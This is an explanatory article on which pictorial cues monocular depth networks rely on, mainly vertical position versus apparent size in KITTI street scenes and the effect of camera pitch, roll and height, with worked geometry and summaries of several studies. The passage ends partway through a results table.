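# Which visual cues monocular depth networks rely on

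## Depth from one image and the cues available

Monocular depth estimation is the task of predicting the distance to every visible point in a single photograph. Robotics, autonomous driving and augmented reality use it because one ordinary camera is simpler and cheaper than a stereo rig or a depth sensor. Neural networks now do the task well on standard benchmarks, but few people had tested how they do it before 2019. That year, van Dijk and de Croon reported in *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?* that four networks estimated the distance of cars from their vertical position in the image and did not use their apparent size. Some geometry makes this result and later ones easier to understand.

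### Why one image does not fix depth

All points along a camera's line of sight project to the same pixel, so the pixel alone gives no information about how far away the surface is. For the same reason, enlarging the whole scene tenfold around the camera would leave the image unchanged.

Wu, Nugent and colleagues (2025), in *Toward A Better Understanding of Monocular Depth Evaluation*, describe several cases in which one image fits more than one scene. A miniature replica looks like the full-size original in a photo. A printed photo of a castle can look exactly like the castle, though its true depth is that of a sheet of paper. A drone in the sky may be large and far away or small and nearby, even when the scale of everything else in the picture is clear. An Ames room is trapezoidal but looks rectangular to the eye. They argue that it would be unreasonable to expect a network to predict the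 room's true shape, because a network trained to do so would also predict trapezoids for ordinary rectangular rooms. A depth network can therefore learn only which of the many possible scenes is most likely.

The lens also makes depth ambiguous. In their survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image*, Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) render one room with two cameras that have different fields of view and positions. The two images look alike, but the distances from the camera differ.

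### What goes in, what comes out, and how the network learns

A depth network takes the colour values of one image and outputs a depth map, which gives a depth for each pixel. It is usually trained in one of three ways. Supervised training reduces the difference between the network's output and depth from a laser scanner, a depth camera or a reconstruction from many views. Stereo training needs no measured depth. The network receives the left image of a pair and predicts each pixel's disparity, the sideways shift between the two views, which is larger for nearer points. Shifting the pixels by those amounts produces an estimate of the right image, and training reduces the mismatch with the real one. Video training works in much the same way, but neighbouring frames replace the second camera's image, and a second network estimates how the camera moved between them. The large recent models train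 on a mix of many datasets, often including rendered scenes, where the depth labels are perfect. One of them, Depth Anything, also trained on 62 million unlabelled photographs, for which other models supplied the depth.

The datasets KITTI and NYU Depth v2 (NYU) come up repeatedly. KITTI contains street scenes from a camera fixed to a moving car, with laser-scanner depth for only about 5% of the pixels in each image. NYU contains indoor scenes from homes and offices, recorded with a Kinect depth camera.

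### Relative depth, metric depth and AbsRel

Metric depth is depth in metres. Relative depth is depth up to an unknown scale and often an unknown shift. When both are unknown, if a map D is a valid answer, so is αD + β for any positive α and any β. Relative depth is easier to learn from mixed sources because a network can train on datasets whose units do not match.

To score a relative depth prediction against measured depth, evaluators first fit the scale, or the scale and shift, that brings the two closest together, a step called alignment. They then usually compute AbsRel, for which lower is better. AbsRel is the mean over all pixels of |p − g| / g, where p is the predicted depth and g is the measured depth.

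If three pixels have true depths of 5, 10 and 20 metres and a network predicts 4, 8 and 18, the relative errors are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, so AbsRel is 0.167. The predictions can be aligned with a single scale factor, the median ratio of true to predicted depth. The ratios are 1.25, 1.25 and 1.11, so the predictions are multiplied by 1.25 to give 5, 10 and 22.5, and AbsRel drops to 0.042. A least-squares fit of both scale and shift lowers it to 0.038. A paper could report any of these three scores as AbsRel. Wu and colleagues warn that metrics with the same name can differ in their alignment.

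In practice, there is a large gap between metric depth error before and after scale correction. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *What the Averages Hide*, ran 11 recent metric-depth models on 4,406 everyday images from seven benchmarks, including KITTI and NYU. For UniK3D, one of the more accurate models, AbsRel averaged 0.134 before alignment and 0.047 after alignment with a single scale factor, even though the model was given the camera's true focal length. They counted an image as a failure when fewer than half its pixels were within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. Even the best model failed on 7.7% of images. Correcting the scale removed 98.3% of the failures across all models. They illustrate the problem with a photo of a blank wall, which could be one metre away or five but has the same flatness and orientation either way.

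In experiments on cues, an aligned score cannot show that a cue has altered the overall scale, because alignment removes any change that stretches the whole scene evenly.

### The pictorial cues

A pictorial cue is a feature of a single image that carries information about depth. The list below follows van Dijk and de Croon, who took their list from research on human vision going back to James Gibson's work in 1950. Some definitions come from *DepthCues* (Danier, Aygün and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests vision models for six such cues.

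| Cue | What it can tell | What it cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical position | Objects on the ground sit closer to the horizon, and so higher in the image, the farther away they are | Nothing reliable about objects off the ground; no distance without the camera's height and tilt |
| Apparent size | The same object looks smaller when it is farther away | Whether an object is small and near or large and far, unless its true size is known |
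| Occlusion | An object that partly hides another is the nearer one | How much nearer |
| Linear perspective | Parallel lines converge with distance, which shows how a road or corridor recedes | Distance in metres (a model corridor converges in the same way); anything at all where the scene has no parallel lines |
| Texture gradient | A surface pattern looks finer and denser where the surface is farther away | Much about plain or irregular surfaces; distance in metres |
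| Shading and shadow | Shading shows relief within a surface; a cast shadow helps to place an object | From shading, how far one object is from another; the reading also depends on where the light is |
| Blur | An object is away from the plane of focus | Whether it is in front of that plane or behind it |
| Haze | Very distant things lose contrast and turn bluish | Much about anything nearer than kilometres |

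The available cues depend on the images. For KITTI, van Dijk and de Croon expected only vertical position and apparent size to be useful, though they did not measure this. The resolution is too low for fine texture or blur, the range is too short for haze, and they judged the remaining cues less relevant to an obstacle's distance.

To isolate individual cues, Liu, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2026), in *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs*, start from a scene with five similar objects, one of them larger and farther away than the rest (or smaller and nearer). They place the camera so that all five appear to be at the same depth. Raising the camera then adds vertical position as a cue, moving it sideways adds occlusion, and a directional light lets near objects cast shadows on far ones. Their baseline was Depth Anything V2, a widely used relative-depth model. Against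 a chance level of 50%, it correctly placed the odd object nearer or farther than the others 52% of the time with no cue, 65% with one and 74% with two.

Two cues were difficult to test alone. Blur by itself gives no depth order except under special conditions. Linear perspective on a ground plane always comes with vertical position, because a camera must be above the ground to see it. The experimenters therefore had to study perspective by removing the ground's texture and comparing the results.

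### Two formulas for distance

Simple geometry gives an object's distance from either its vertical position in the image or its apparent size. In a pinhole camera, all light passes through a single point and forms an image on a plane at distance f from that point, where f is the focal length in pixels. A point at depth Z and V metres below the camera's axis appears v pixels below the centre of the image. The line of sight forms two similar triangles, one inside the camera and one outside, so v / f = V / Z, or v = fV / Z.

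Apply this to the top and the bottom of an upright object of true height H. The difference between the two rows is its apparent size, h = fH / Z, and therefore

**Z = fH / h**

Now apply it to the point where the object touches the ground. If the camera is level and stands at a height Y above flat ground, the contact point lies Y metres below the axis and appears at row y = fY / Z, counting downward from the centre. As Z grows, y shrinks towards zero, so the horizon of the ground plane runs through the centre of the image. A slight tilt of the camera moves the whole picture up or down by roughly the same number of pixels. The horizon goes to some row y<sub>h</sub> and the contact point moves with it, which leaves y − y<sub>h</sub> = fY / Z, and so

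**Z = fY / (y − y<sub>h</sub>)**

Both formulas need the focal length, which a network trained on one camera can learn implicitly without being given it. The size formula also needs the object's true height, so the network must have some idea of what the object is. The position formula works for any kind of object, but it needs flat ground, a visible contact point and a known camera pose, meaning the height Y and the horizon row y<sub>h</sub>. Van Dijk and de Croon point out that KITTI roughly satisfies both sets of conditions. Its road is nearly flat, its camera hardly moves relative to the car, and most of its objects belong to a few classes of fairly uniform size.

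The size and position formulas go wrong in different ways. Suppose f is 700 pixels, the camera is 1.6 metres above the road and the car ahead is 1.5 metres tall. At 20 metres the car is 52.5 pixels high and touches the road 56 pixels below the horizon; at 40 metres it is 26.25 pixels high and touches the road 28 pixels below. Either formula recovers the distance. If a van 1.8 metres tall replaces the car at 20 metres but the assumed height stays at 1.5, the size formula gives 16.7 metres, while the position formula still gives 20. For the original car, tilting the camera up by less than one degree is enough to move everything 10 pixels down the image. If the assumed horizon stays where it was, the tilt doesn't affect the size formula, but the position formula gives 17 metres for the car at 20 and about 29 for the car at 40.

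### Why a good score does not reveal the cue

Dividing one formula by the other cancels the distance, leaving h / (y − y<sub>h</sub>) = H / Y. For the car above, the ratio is 0.94 whether it is 10 metres away or 100. As cars recede down a flat road, their apparent size and their distance below the horizon shrink in proportion, so a network that used only apparent size would produce the same depth maps, and the same AbsRel, as one that used only position below the horizon. Testing on more images from the same camera would not distinguish the two networks, because the cues stay proportional in those images too.

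Psychologists had long since encountered this problem in human vision. Bruno and Cutting (1988), in *Minimodularity and the Perception of Layout*, wrote that natural scenes overspecify depth because they offer many sources of information at once, any one of which might be enough. No single cue is reliable everywhere, as Sinauer's *Sensation & Perception, 4e* notes, and people usually manage by combining several. Photographs used to test machines have the same redundancy. Liu, Kotseruba and Tsotsos hand-labelled a random sample of 100 images from *DepthCues* and found occlusion, vertical position, relative size and linear perspective in 60 to 80% of them.

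An image may contain a cue that a network does not represent in its internal features, and a network may represent a cue that its output does not depend on. The geometry above shows only which cues are available in the image.

### Interventions, probes and attribution

In an intervention, researchers change one property of the input, hold the others fixed and record how the output changes. This gives the most direct evidence that the output depends on a cue. Van Dijk and de Croon used interventions, treating each network as a black box. They also included control images in which an inserted car changed in both size and position, as a real car would with distance. Without such a control, a strange depth map might only mean that the network processes pasted cars poorly.

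Some interventions create a cue conflict, an image in which two cues imply different depths. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, describe the best-known case from image classification, a cat with the skin of an elephant. Standard networks label it by its skin, an instance of texture bias. For depth, *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes rendered scenes in which the depth, size and vertical position of two objects vary independently. Perspective and object shape can disrupt the intended arrangement, so the experimenters measure size and position in the rendered image and adjust the scene until the chosen cue favours the wrong object.

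An experiment that puts two cues in conflict shows only which one prevails. If a car is shrunk while the point where it touches the ground stays fixed, and the predicted distance does not change, then size had no influence while position was available. The network might still use size when position is uninformative, but testing that would take another experiment.

Probes test what a network represents. The experimenter freezes the network, extracts its internal features and trains a small model on them to answer a question about a cue. In Danier and colleagues' benchmark, the question for vertical position is where the horizon lies, and the question for size is which of two objects is larger in three dimensions. A successful probe shows that the information can be recovered from the features, but not that the part of the network that produces the depth map uses it. For example, the features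 may reveal where the horizon lies even if the network doesn't use the horizon to compute distance. Danier and colleagues also note that an output that violates a cue does not prove that the cue is absent from the model.

Attribution identifies which pixels contributed most to a prediction, but the same pixels can serve several cues. If an attribution map highlights the lower edge of a car, the network may be using the row of that edge, the height of the car measured from it, or the dark shadow underneath. Van Dijk and de Croon make a similar complaint about attribution and about feature visualisation, which searches for the images that most strongly activate a given unit. Both methods describe what a network is sensitive to at a low level, without linking this to depth cues. Attribution maps are a good source of hypotheses to test with interventions.

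### When a cue becomes a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. Their toy example is a small network trained to distinguish stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned to classify them by location. Classifying by shape would also have worked on the training images, as would counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Tests on images with the original arrangement could not have shown which of the three rules the network had learned.

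Vertical position is a legitimate depth cue wherever the formula's assumptions hold. A network that located the horizon in each new image could still apply the formula after the camera tilted. A second network that had only memorised where the horizon falls in KITTI would be relying on a shortcut, but it would score almost the same as the first on KITTI.

The test for each of the following cases is therefore whether the rule fails when the correlation it depends on is broken. For vertical position, that means tilting the camera, changing its height or lifting an object off the ground. For apparent size, it means showing a familiar kind of object at an unfamiliar size, such as a toy car. Geirhos and colleagues add that a good test needs a well-defined correct answer, which rules out some tests of depth estimation. If a picture could show either a printed castle or a real one, a network that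 mistakes the print for a real castle has given the sensible answer. A tilted street scene is a fairer test because the car ahead is at one particular distance, and the horizon or the converging edges of the road usually give enough information to correct for the tilt.

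## Vertical position against apparent size in street scenes

In ordinary street images, a car's apparent size and its distance below the horizon shrink in proportion as the car gets farther away. Van Dijk and de Croon broke this link by pasting cars into KITTI images at sizes and positions that no longer matched. In their May 2019 preprint, they tested only one network, MonoDepth, and wrote that they did not yet know whether others behaved the same way. They repeated the experiment on three more networks for the version they presented later that year at ICCV, a computer vision conference.

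### The four networks

All four are convolutional networks that learned from KITTI's street scenes. They differ mainly in their training signal.

Godard, Mac Aodha and Brostow (2016), in *Unsupervised Monocular Depth Estimation with Left-Right Consistency*, trained MonoDepth on stereo pairs. The network predicts two disparity maps, one for each camera, from the left image alone. Training penalises disagreement between the two maps as well as errors in the images reconstructed from them.

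*Unsupervised Learning of Depth and Ego-Motion from Video* (Zhou, Brown and colleagues, 2017) introduced SfMLearner, which learned from three-frame video clips and used a second network, the pose network, to estimate the camera's movement. The method assumes that only the camera moves, so a learned mask gives less weight to pixels that break this assumption, such as those on moving cars.

LKVOLearner, introduced in *Learning Depth from Monocular Videos using Direct Methods* (Wang, Buenaposada and colleagues, 2017), also trains on three-frame clips. It calculates the camera's movement with direct visual odometry, an existing algorithm that uses the predicted depth to search for the movement that best lines up the pixels of two frames. The most accurate variant starts this search from a pose network's estimate. Wang and colleagues also fixed a flaw in the earlier video method, which penalised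 uneven maps of inverse depth (one divided by depth) during training. The network could always lower that penalty by shrinking the whole map, and training eventually collapsed. Dividing each map by its mean removed the problem.

Semodepth is the only one of the four networks trained with measured depth. Kuznietsov, Stückler and Leibe (2017, *Semi-Supervised Deep Learning for Monocular Depth Map Prediction*) trained it using laser readings where they had them and stereo matching across the whole image.

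The networks also differ in accuracy, with published AbsRel on the usual KITTI test split of 0.113 for Semodepth, 0.148 for MonoDepth, 0.151 for LKVOLearner and 0.208 for SfMLearner. The comparison is rough because the two video-trained networks produce only relative depth, which is aligned with the measured depth before scoring.

### Pasting cars at the wrong size or position

Van Dijk and de Croon cut objects, mostly cars, out of images in KITTI's scene flow dataset. They labeled each object with its position and orientation relative to the camera, for example one lane to the left and facing the camera. They then marked the free places in their test images and used the labels to match objects to places, so a car from the left lane went into an empty left lane.

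An object at its original size and position has a relative distance of 1.0. They raised this in steps of 0.1 up to 3.0, three times as far away. If Z is the original distance and Z′ the new one, the object's size is multiplied by

**s = Z / Z′**

and its ground contact point moves from (x, y) to

**x′ = x · Z / Z′**

**y′ = y<sub>h</sub> + (y − y<sub>h</sub>) · Z / Z′**

Here x and y are measured from the centre of the image, and y<sub>h</sub> is the horizon row, assumed to be the same in every image. At twice the distance, a car appears half as tall, and the point where it touches the road is half as far below the horizon. The car also moves halfway towards the central column, because the lanes of a straight road converge.

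They made three sets of images from these equations. In the control set, both size and position changed, as they would for a real car. In the position-only set, the contact point moved but the car kept its original size. In the size-only set, the car shrank but its contact point stayed in place.

To measure the distance to the car, van Dijk and de Croon averaged the depth map over a flat patch on its front or rear, around the headlights or tail-lights according to their preprint. They avoided averaging over the whole car because its estimated length very likely depends on its apparent size, so including it could make the distance seem to depend on size as well.

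The experiment tested only whether the networks estimated a car at relative distance 2.0 to be twice as far away as the same car at 1.0. It did not use the car's true distance in metres, although the laser data could have supplied it. Relative distance suits SfMLearner and LKVOLearner because their estimates have a constant unknown scale, which cancels when one distance is divided by another.

### The estimates followed position

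The table gives the outcome for each network. The sample size was N = 1,862.

| Network | Training signal | Position and size | Position only | Size only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoDepth | Stereo pairs | Close to the true relative distance | Slight overestimate | No change |
| SfMLearner | Video | Close to the true relative distance | Slight overestimate | No change |
| Semodepth | Laser depth and stereo pairs | Close to the true relative distance | Slight underestimate | No change |
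| LKVOLearner | Video | Overestimate | Overestimate | No change |

The control images show that three of the networks could handle pasted cars. When only position changed, all four still roughly estimated the distance, though with a bias. The standard deviation also grew, at least for MonoDepth, the only network for which van Dijk and de Croon plotted it. When only size changed, the estimated distance stayed the same in all four networks, even when a car was shrunk to a third of its original size.

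LKVOLearner's result is harder to interpret because the network already overestimated distance when both cues agreed. Its overestimate in the position-only images may therefore be unrelated to the missing size cue. Van Dijk and de Croon offer no explanation. One possible cause is moving traffic, because a car ahead that drives at the camera's own speed hardly shifts between frames, like a very distant object. Wang and colleagues list moving objects as a weakness of their method. But SfMLearner was trained on the same kind of video and did well on the control images, so traffic can't be the whole explanation.

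All four networks followed vertical position despite their different training signals, so van Dijk and de Croon suggest that the behaviour is general and does not depend strongly on the architecture or training method. The range of accuracy supports this, since SfMLearner's AbsRel is nearly twice Semodepth's, yet neither responded to size alone. But all four networks used convolutional layers and were trained on KITTI, so comparing them cannot rule out either as the cause.

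### One car at 15 and 30 metres

The focal length and height of KITTI's cameras show how strongly the cues disagree in these images. Calibration data for one recording day give a focal length of 721.5 pixels, though this can vary slightly between days because the team recalibrated after each day's recording. *Vision meets Robotics*, by Geiger, Lenz and colleagues, gives the height of all the cameras as 1.65 metres above the road.

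A car 1.5 metres tall at a distance of 15 metres touches the ground 721.5 × 1.65 / 15 = 79.4 pixels below the horizon, and its height in the image is 721.5 × 1.5 / 15 = 72.2 pixels. At 30 metres both numbers halve. The table shows what each cue implies when the relative distance goes from 1.0 to 2.0.

| Image | Contact point below horizon | Height of car | Distance from position | Distance from size |
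|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original car | 79.4 px | 72.2 px | 15 m | 15 m |
| Position and size | 39.7 px | 36.1 px | 30 m | 30 m |
| Position only | 39.7 px | 72.2 px | 30 m | 15 m |
| Size only | 79.4 px | 36.1 px | 15 m | 30 m |

In the size-only image, a network that used only size would double its estimate to 30 metres, and one that used only position would keep it at 15. A network that weighted the two equally would estimate 22.5 metres. All four networks behaved like the one that used only position.

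That was also the sensible answer, because a car 0.75 metres tall standing on the road 15 metres away fits everything in the picture. If the car were a normal one 30 metres away, its contact point, 79.4 pixels below the horizon, would lie 3.3 metres below the camera. That is 1.65 metres under the road, where the road would hide it.

People also seem to judge a car's distance by its vertical position in the image more than by its apparent size. In TU Delft's *How deep neural networks see distances in a single image*, van Dijk says that he and de Croon realised only very late in the research that they had a similar impression. A shrunken car low in the image looked to them like a remote-controlled toy driving close by.

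The car in the position-only image can be read in two ways. At 30 metres, a car 72.2 pixels tall would be 3 metres high, as tall as a small truck. Its roof would be 32.5 pixels above the horizon, whereas on flat ground anything lower than the camera appears entirely below the horizon. It could also be a normal car at 15 metres, floating 0.8 metres above the road. Both readings are strange, but neither is as impossible as a visible car under the road surface.

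The size-only images therefore put size in conflict with vertical position, which was the more reliable cue. A network that had fully learned the geometry would have given the same answer as one that had never learned to use size. Testing whether the networks can use size without a visible contact point would require hiding the bottom of the car, for example behind a wall, and then changing the car's size.

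### Did size play no part at all?

Van Dijk and de Croon write in their abstract that all the networks "ignore the apparent size of known obstacles". They are more careful in their results, where they write that the networks rely "primarily" on position and that their behaviour changes somewhat when the size information is removed. This change is the bias and extra spread in the position-only images, which holding size fixed should not have caused if size had no influence.

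The networks may have given size a small weight. If a network's estimate were 90% position and 10% size, the position-only image of the car above at relative distance 2.0 would give 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 15 = 28.5 metres, a relative distance of 1.9. The size-only image would give 16.5 metres, or 1.1. So even a small fixed weight on size predicts an underestimate when only position changes and a slight rise when only size changes.

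A fixed average of vertical position and apparent size does not explain the results for any of the four networks. It predicts that a network will underestimate the distance of cars that look too large for their distance, but MonoDepth, SfMLearner and LKVOLearner overestimated it. Semodepth did underestimate it, but its distance estimates did not rise in the size-only images.

The position of the measured patch might affect the distance estimate. If the example car's lights are 0.75 metres above the road, the patch lies 21.6 pixels below the horizon in the control image at relative distance 2.0. In the position-only image, the car is twice as tall, so the patch is only 3.6 pixels below the horizon, on a row where the road would be about 330 metres away. If the estimate depends partly on the patch's row as well as on the contact point, the network will overestimate the car's distance.

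This effect would run the other way in the size-only images. As the car shrinks, the patch moves down towards the fixed contact point, from 43.3 to 61.3 pixels below the horizon, and the network would estimate a nearer distance. If size had a weak effect, making the smaller car seem farther away, the two effects could cancel out. Van Dijk and de Croon did not test this possibility, but it means that a flat line in the size-only condition does not quite prove that size has no influence.

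The fixed horizon row in the placement equation is another source of error, because the true horizon in KITTI images varies by about 10 pixels either way. For the example car at relative distance 3.0, the equation puts the contact point 26.5 pixels below the assumed horizon. A network that located the true horizon perfectly would output a relative distance of 4.2 if that horizon were 10 pixels lower than assumed, and 2.5 if it were 10 pixels higher. The overestimate is larger than the underestimate, so these errors would produce some overestimation as well as spread.

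The control images use the same placement equation, so the horizon alone cannot explain why the spread was larger when size stayed fixed. The network may have made modest use of size, with the car's normal shrinking helping to steady the estimate in the control images. Alternatively, the oversized cars may have been unfamiliar to the network, since they covered more of the background and rose above the horizon in places where a normal car would not. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

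Pasting can also leave traces unrelated to either cue, such as a hard outline or lighting that doesn't match the street. The control images are a good safeguard against this, because the same cars with the same outlines gave roughly correct distances in three networks. But the control images contain no oversized cars, so they are a weaker safeguard for the position-only images. The experiment also only shrank cars or moved them away, so it did not test whether enlarging a car makes it seem nearer.

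The sample is also less varied than one might expect from N = 1,862. KITTI's scene flow training set has only 200 images, so many of the measurements probably share a car or a background. This matters little for the main result, which was the same in all four networks, but it is a reason not to read much into the smaller biases.

### Why position is the more useful cue on KITTI

A network could learn to use vertical position or apparent size equally well for a single car of known height on a flat road, but position has a large advantage over a whole KITTI image.

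Part of the advantage comes from how uniform the recordings are. Geiger and colleagues made them all from one station wagon in and around Karlsruhe, in daytime, on five days in September and October 2011. All the cameras stayed at the same height above the road, so a given image row corresponds to nearly the same distance along the road in every picture.

A network can achieve much of its accuracy on KITTI by learning how depth depends on a pixel's position in the image. Godard and colleagues report a baseline that ignores the photograph and always predicts the training set's average depth at each position. On KITTI, it puts 63.8% of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of their true depth, compared with 80.3% for MonoDepth trained on the same dataset. Its AbsRel is 0.361, while the same kind of baseline has an AbsRel of 0.893 on Make3D, a set of outdoor photographs with much more varied viewpoints,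 though the scoring there differs somewhat. The average depth varies with column as well as row, so these results don't isolate the effect of vertical position.

A network can also learn how vertical position relates to depth from the road itself, because the relation holds for every visible point on flat ground, whether or not a car is there. The network has to learn this relation to get the road's depth right, and the image row where a car touches the ground then gives the car's distance. Bare road provides no similar training for apparent size, because it has no height to measure.

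For distant cars on KITTI, however, apparent size could be a better cue than vertical position. For the example car at 30 metres, an error of 10 pixels in the network's assumed horizon would shift the position estimate to 24 or 40 metres. A car 10 centimetres shorter or taller than assumed would shift the size estimate only to 32.1 or 28.1 metres. An ideal estimator would give size more weight as cars get farther away.

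Training gives a network little reason to learn to use apparent size. A car 1.7 metres wide at 30 metres covers about 41 by 36 pixels, or 0.3% of a KITTI image, and the training error is mostly an average over pixels. Getting the road slightly wrong would add far more to that error than misplacing one distant car. This is probably part of why the networks relied more on vertical position, although van Dijk and de Croon did not test it.

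Their result therefore concerns networks that learned from one camera at one height and were tested on images from that same camera. Godard and colleagues had already seen that such learning can be closely tied to the camera. They trained a version of MonoDepth only on Cityscapes, which contains street scenes from German cities, and tested it on KITTI. Its AbsRel was 0.699, against 0.124 for the version trained on KITTI. Its depth estimates were within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth for only 5.3% of pixels, but within a factor of about 1.95 for 86.2%. They attribute the failure to the difference in camera calibration.

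Kuznietsov and colleagues expected a similar problem in the opposite direction. They warned that Semodepth, trained on KITTI, might not capture absolute depth well on Cityscapes, where the camera and its position on the car are different. Neither case shows which cue is at fault, because a new focal length causes errors in both formulas.

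## Changes of camera pitch, roll and height

The position formula, Z = fY / (y − y<sub>h</sub>), needs the camera's height Y and the horizon level y<sub>h</sub>. The four networks that followed the vertical position of pasted cars could have assumed fixed values for both, because KITTI's camera always sat at the same height and at nearly the same angle. Or they could have estimated the values from each image, for example from the horizon or from the point where the edges of the road converge. Assumed values become wrong when the camera tilts or moves to a taller vehicle.

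Pitch is easier to estimate from an image than camera height, because the horizon reveals the pitch, but an empty flat road with no markings looks the same from any height. To work out the height, a network needs something of known size in the picture. An object's image height divided by its contact point's distance below the horizon equals its real height divided by the camera's height, or h / (y − y<sub>h</sub>) = H / Y. For a car 1.5 metres tall, this ratio is 0.91 if the camera is 1.65 metres up and 0.75 if it is 2 metres up. A network that ignores apparent size cannot use this ratio.

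### Finding the horizon in a depth map

A depth network does not output a horizon, so van Dijk and de Croon recovered one from the road in the depth map. For two cameras B metres apart, a point at depth Z has disparity d = fB / Z. Putting the position formula in place of Z gives, for any point on a flat road,

**d = B(y − y<sub>h</sub>) / Y**

Disparity therefore falls linearly as the row approaches the horizon, where it reaches zero. To find the horizon, Van Dijk and de Croon fitted a line to disparity against row in a central strip of road and extended it to zero disparity. They used RANSAC, which tries many small random samples and keeps the line that fits the most points, so a few stray pixels have little effect. They averaged five fits per image. The method also works for networks that predict only relative depth, because multiplying every disparity by a constant does not move the point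 where the line reaches zero.

They first applied this to MonoDepth's output for 1,892 unmodified KITTI images, in which the car's suspension and slopes in the road move the horizon by about 10 pixels either way. They took the true horizon from the laser scanner data. A plot of estimated against true horizon would have a slope of 1 if MonoDepth fully tracked the horizon and 0 if it assumed a fixed camera pose. The measured slope was 0.60, with a correlation of 0.50.

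That correlation is low enough to make the slope uncertain. The true horizon accounted for only a quarter of the variance in the estimated horizon, and errors in the laser-based horizon would flatten the slope even if the network tracked the horizon perfectly. Van Dijk and de Croon had similar concerns about the laser data and the small range of movement, so they ran another test in which they controlled the shift.

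### Shifted and tilted crops

They cut a window of 993 by 300 pixels out of each image at seven heights, from 30 pixels above the centre to 30 pixels below it. Raising the window moves the road and the horizon down within the crop, much as tilting the camera up would. A shift of 30 pixels imitates a tilt of 2 to 3 degrees. They measured how far the horizon moved from its estimated position in the central crop, so the test did not depend on the laser.

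All four networks detected the shift but underestimated it. For MonoDepth, van Dijk and de Croon report in their preprint a slope of 0.71 and a correlation of 0.92 over 1,358 crops from 194 images, after removing six outliers. This is much stronger evidence of partial correction than the first test provided, because they knew the exact size of each shift.

To see whether the missing correction affected objects as well as the road, Van Dijk and de Croon selected obstacles by hand in the same images and compared their disparities across the crops. The disparities changed with the crop's vertical position, although they should have stayed the same because an obstacle's distance from the horizon is the same in every crop. They took this as a sign that the networks use an object's row in the image and not its distance from the horizon.

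The change in disparity shows that the row matters, but it is less clear whether the row matters more than distance to the horizon. If a network used only the row, its estimate of the road's horizon would not move with the true horizon, and the slope would be 0. MonoDepth's slope of 0.71 is closer to the slope of 1 that full tracking would give. If its estimates for cars follow its estimates for the road, it corrects for about 70% of a shift, and the other 30% or so becomes an error in distance. Van Dijk and de Croon plotted the change in the obstacles' disparity but did not compare it with the change a purely row-based network would produce, a comparison that would have settled which cue matters more.

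For roll, they cut out smaller windows, 807 by 244 pixels, at angles of up to 10 degrees either way. From each depth map, they then kept only the pixels within a narrow range of depths. On a flat road, these pixels form a level line across the image, which tilts when the camera rolls. They measured the line's angle with a Hough transform, a standard method for detecting straight lines. Across 189 images, all four networks detected the roll but underestimated it, much as they had with pitch.

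### How large an error partial correction leaves

Suppose the camera tilts up, the horizon moves down the image, and the horizon that the network uses lags δ pixels behind. The network then treats an object's contact point as δ pixels farther below the horizon than it is, and estimates

**Ẑ = fY / (y − y<sub>h</sub> + δ) = Z / (1 + Zδ / (fY))**

When δ is small compared with y − y<sub>h</sub>, the error is approximately

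**Z − Ẑ ≈ Z²δ / (fY)**

The error in metres grows with the square of the distance, so an object twice as far away has four times the error. If the camera tilts down, the error changes sign and the network overestimates the distance.

The table applies this to KITTI's camera (f = 721.5 pixels, Y = 1.65 metres) for a horizon shift of 10 pixels, or about 0.8 degrees of pitch. The values are calculated, not measured. The rows with a lag of 10 pixels are for a network that assumes a fixed horizon. The rows with a lag of 2.9 pixels assume that the estimates for objects correct for 71% of the shift, as MonoDepth's estimates for the road did.

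| True distance | Lag δ | Estimate, camera tilted up | Estimate, camera tilted down | Approximate error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 m | 10 px | 13.3 m | 17.2 m | 1.9 m |
| 15 m | 2.9 px | 14.5 m | 15.6 m | 0.5 m |
| 30 m | 10 px | 24.0 m | 40.1 m | 7.6 m |
| 30 m | 2.9 px | 28.0 m | 32.4 m | 2.2 m |

Partial correction therefore removes most of the error, but at 30 metres a tilt at the edge of KITTI's normal range would still shift the estimate by more than 2 metres.

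Roll produces the same kind of error, but it varies across the image. When the camera rolls by an angle ω, the horizon slopes, moving up or down by x · tan ω at x pixels from the centre. If a network doesn't account for 2 degrees of roll, its horizon is off by 10.5 pixels for a car 300 pixels to one side of the centre. Its depth estimates are then too small for cars on one side of the road and too large for cars on the other.

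A wrong camera height has a simpler effect. If a network assumes 1.65 metres but the camera is 2 metres above the road, every contact point lies farther below the horizon than the network expects for its distance, and

**Ẑ = (1.65 / 2.0) · Z = 0.825 Z**

A car at 15 metres would appear to be at 12.4 metres, and one at 30 metres would appear to be at 24.8. The error is proportionally the same at every distance, so fitting a scale factor before scoring would hide it completely. Van Dijk and de Croon could not test a change in camera height with crops, because raising the camera shifts near objects in the image more than distant ones, while moving the crop window shifts them all equally.

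### Testing camera height in simulation

In *GenDepth*, Koledić, Petrović and colleagues (2023) trained a depth network on images from a single camera set-up in the CARLA driving simulator, then tested it while changing one camera parameter at a time. They lowered the camera from 1.5 to 1.2 metres in one test and pitched it by 10 degrees in another. The network still drew the outlines of objects correctly, but its depths for the ground and the objects on it were much less accurate.

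Vertical position predicted most of the pattern, and Koledić and colleagues concluded that the network also used other cues they could not identify. They also raised the horizontal focal length from 1,824 to 2,400 pixels, which makes every object about 32% wider in the image without changing its height or vertical position. Accuracy did not fall, although a network that judged distance by the apparent width of cars should have placed them nearer.

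In *CHARM3R*, Kumar, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured how camera height affects monocular 3D detection, in which a network draws a three-dimensional box around each object and so has to estimate one depth per object instead of one per pixel. They trained detectors on 25,000 CARLA images taken at the height of a car's camera. They tested them on 5,000 images of a different simulated town, rendered at heights from 0.70 metres lower, as on a small delivery robot, to 0.76 metres higher, as on a truck.

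The table gives results for GUP Net, one of their two detectors. AP is average precision in percent, and higher is better. A predicted box counts as correct only if its overlap with the true box is at least 70% of the total volume the two boxes cover. A positive depth error means the detector placed objects too far away on average.

| Version of GUP Net | AP at −0.70 m | AP at car height | AP at +0.76 m | Mean depth error at −0.70 m | Mean depth error at +0.76 m |
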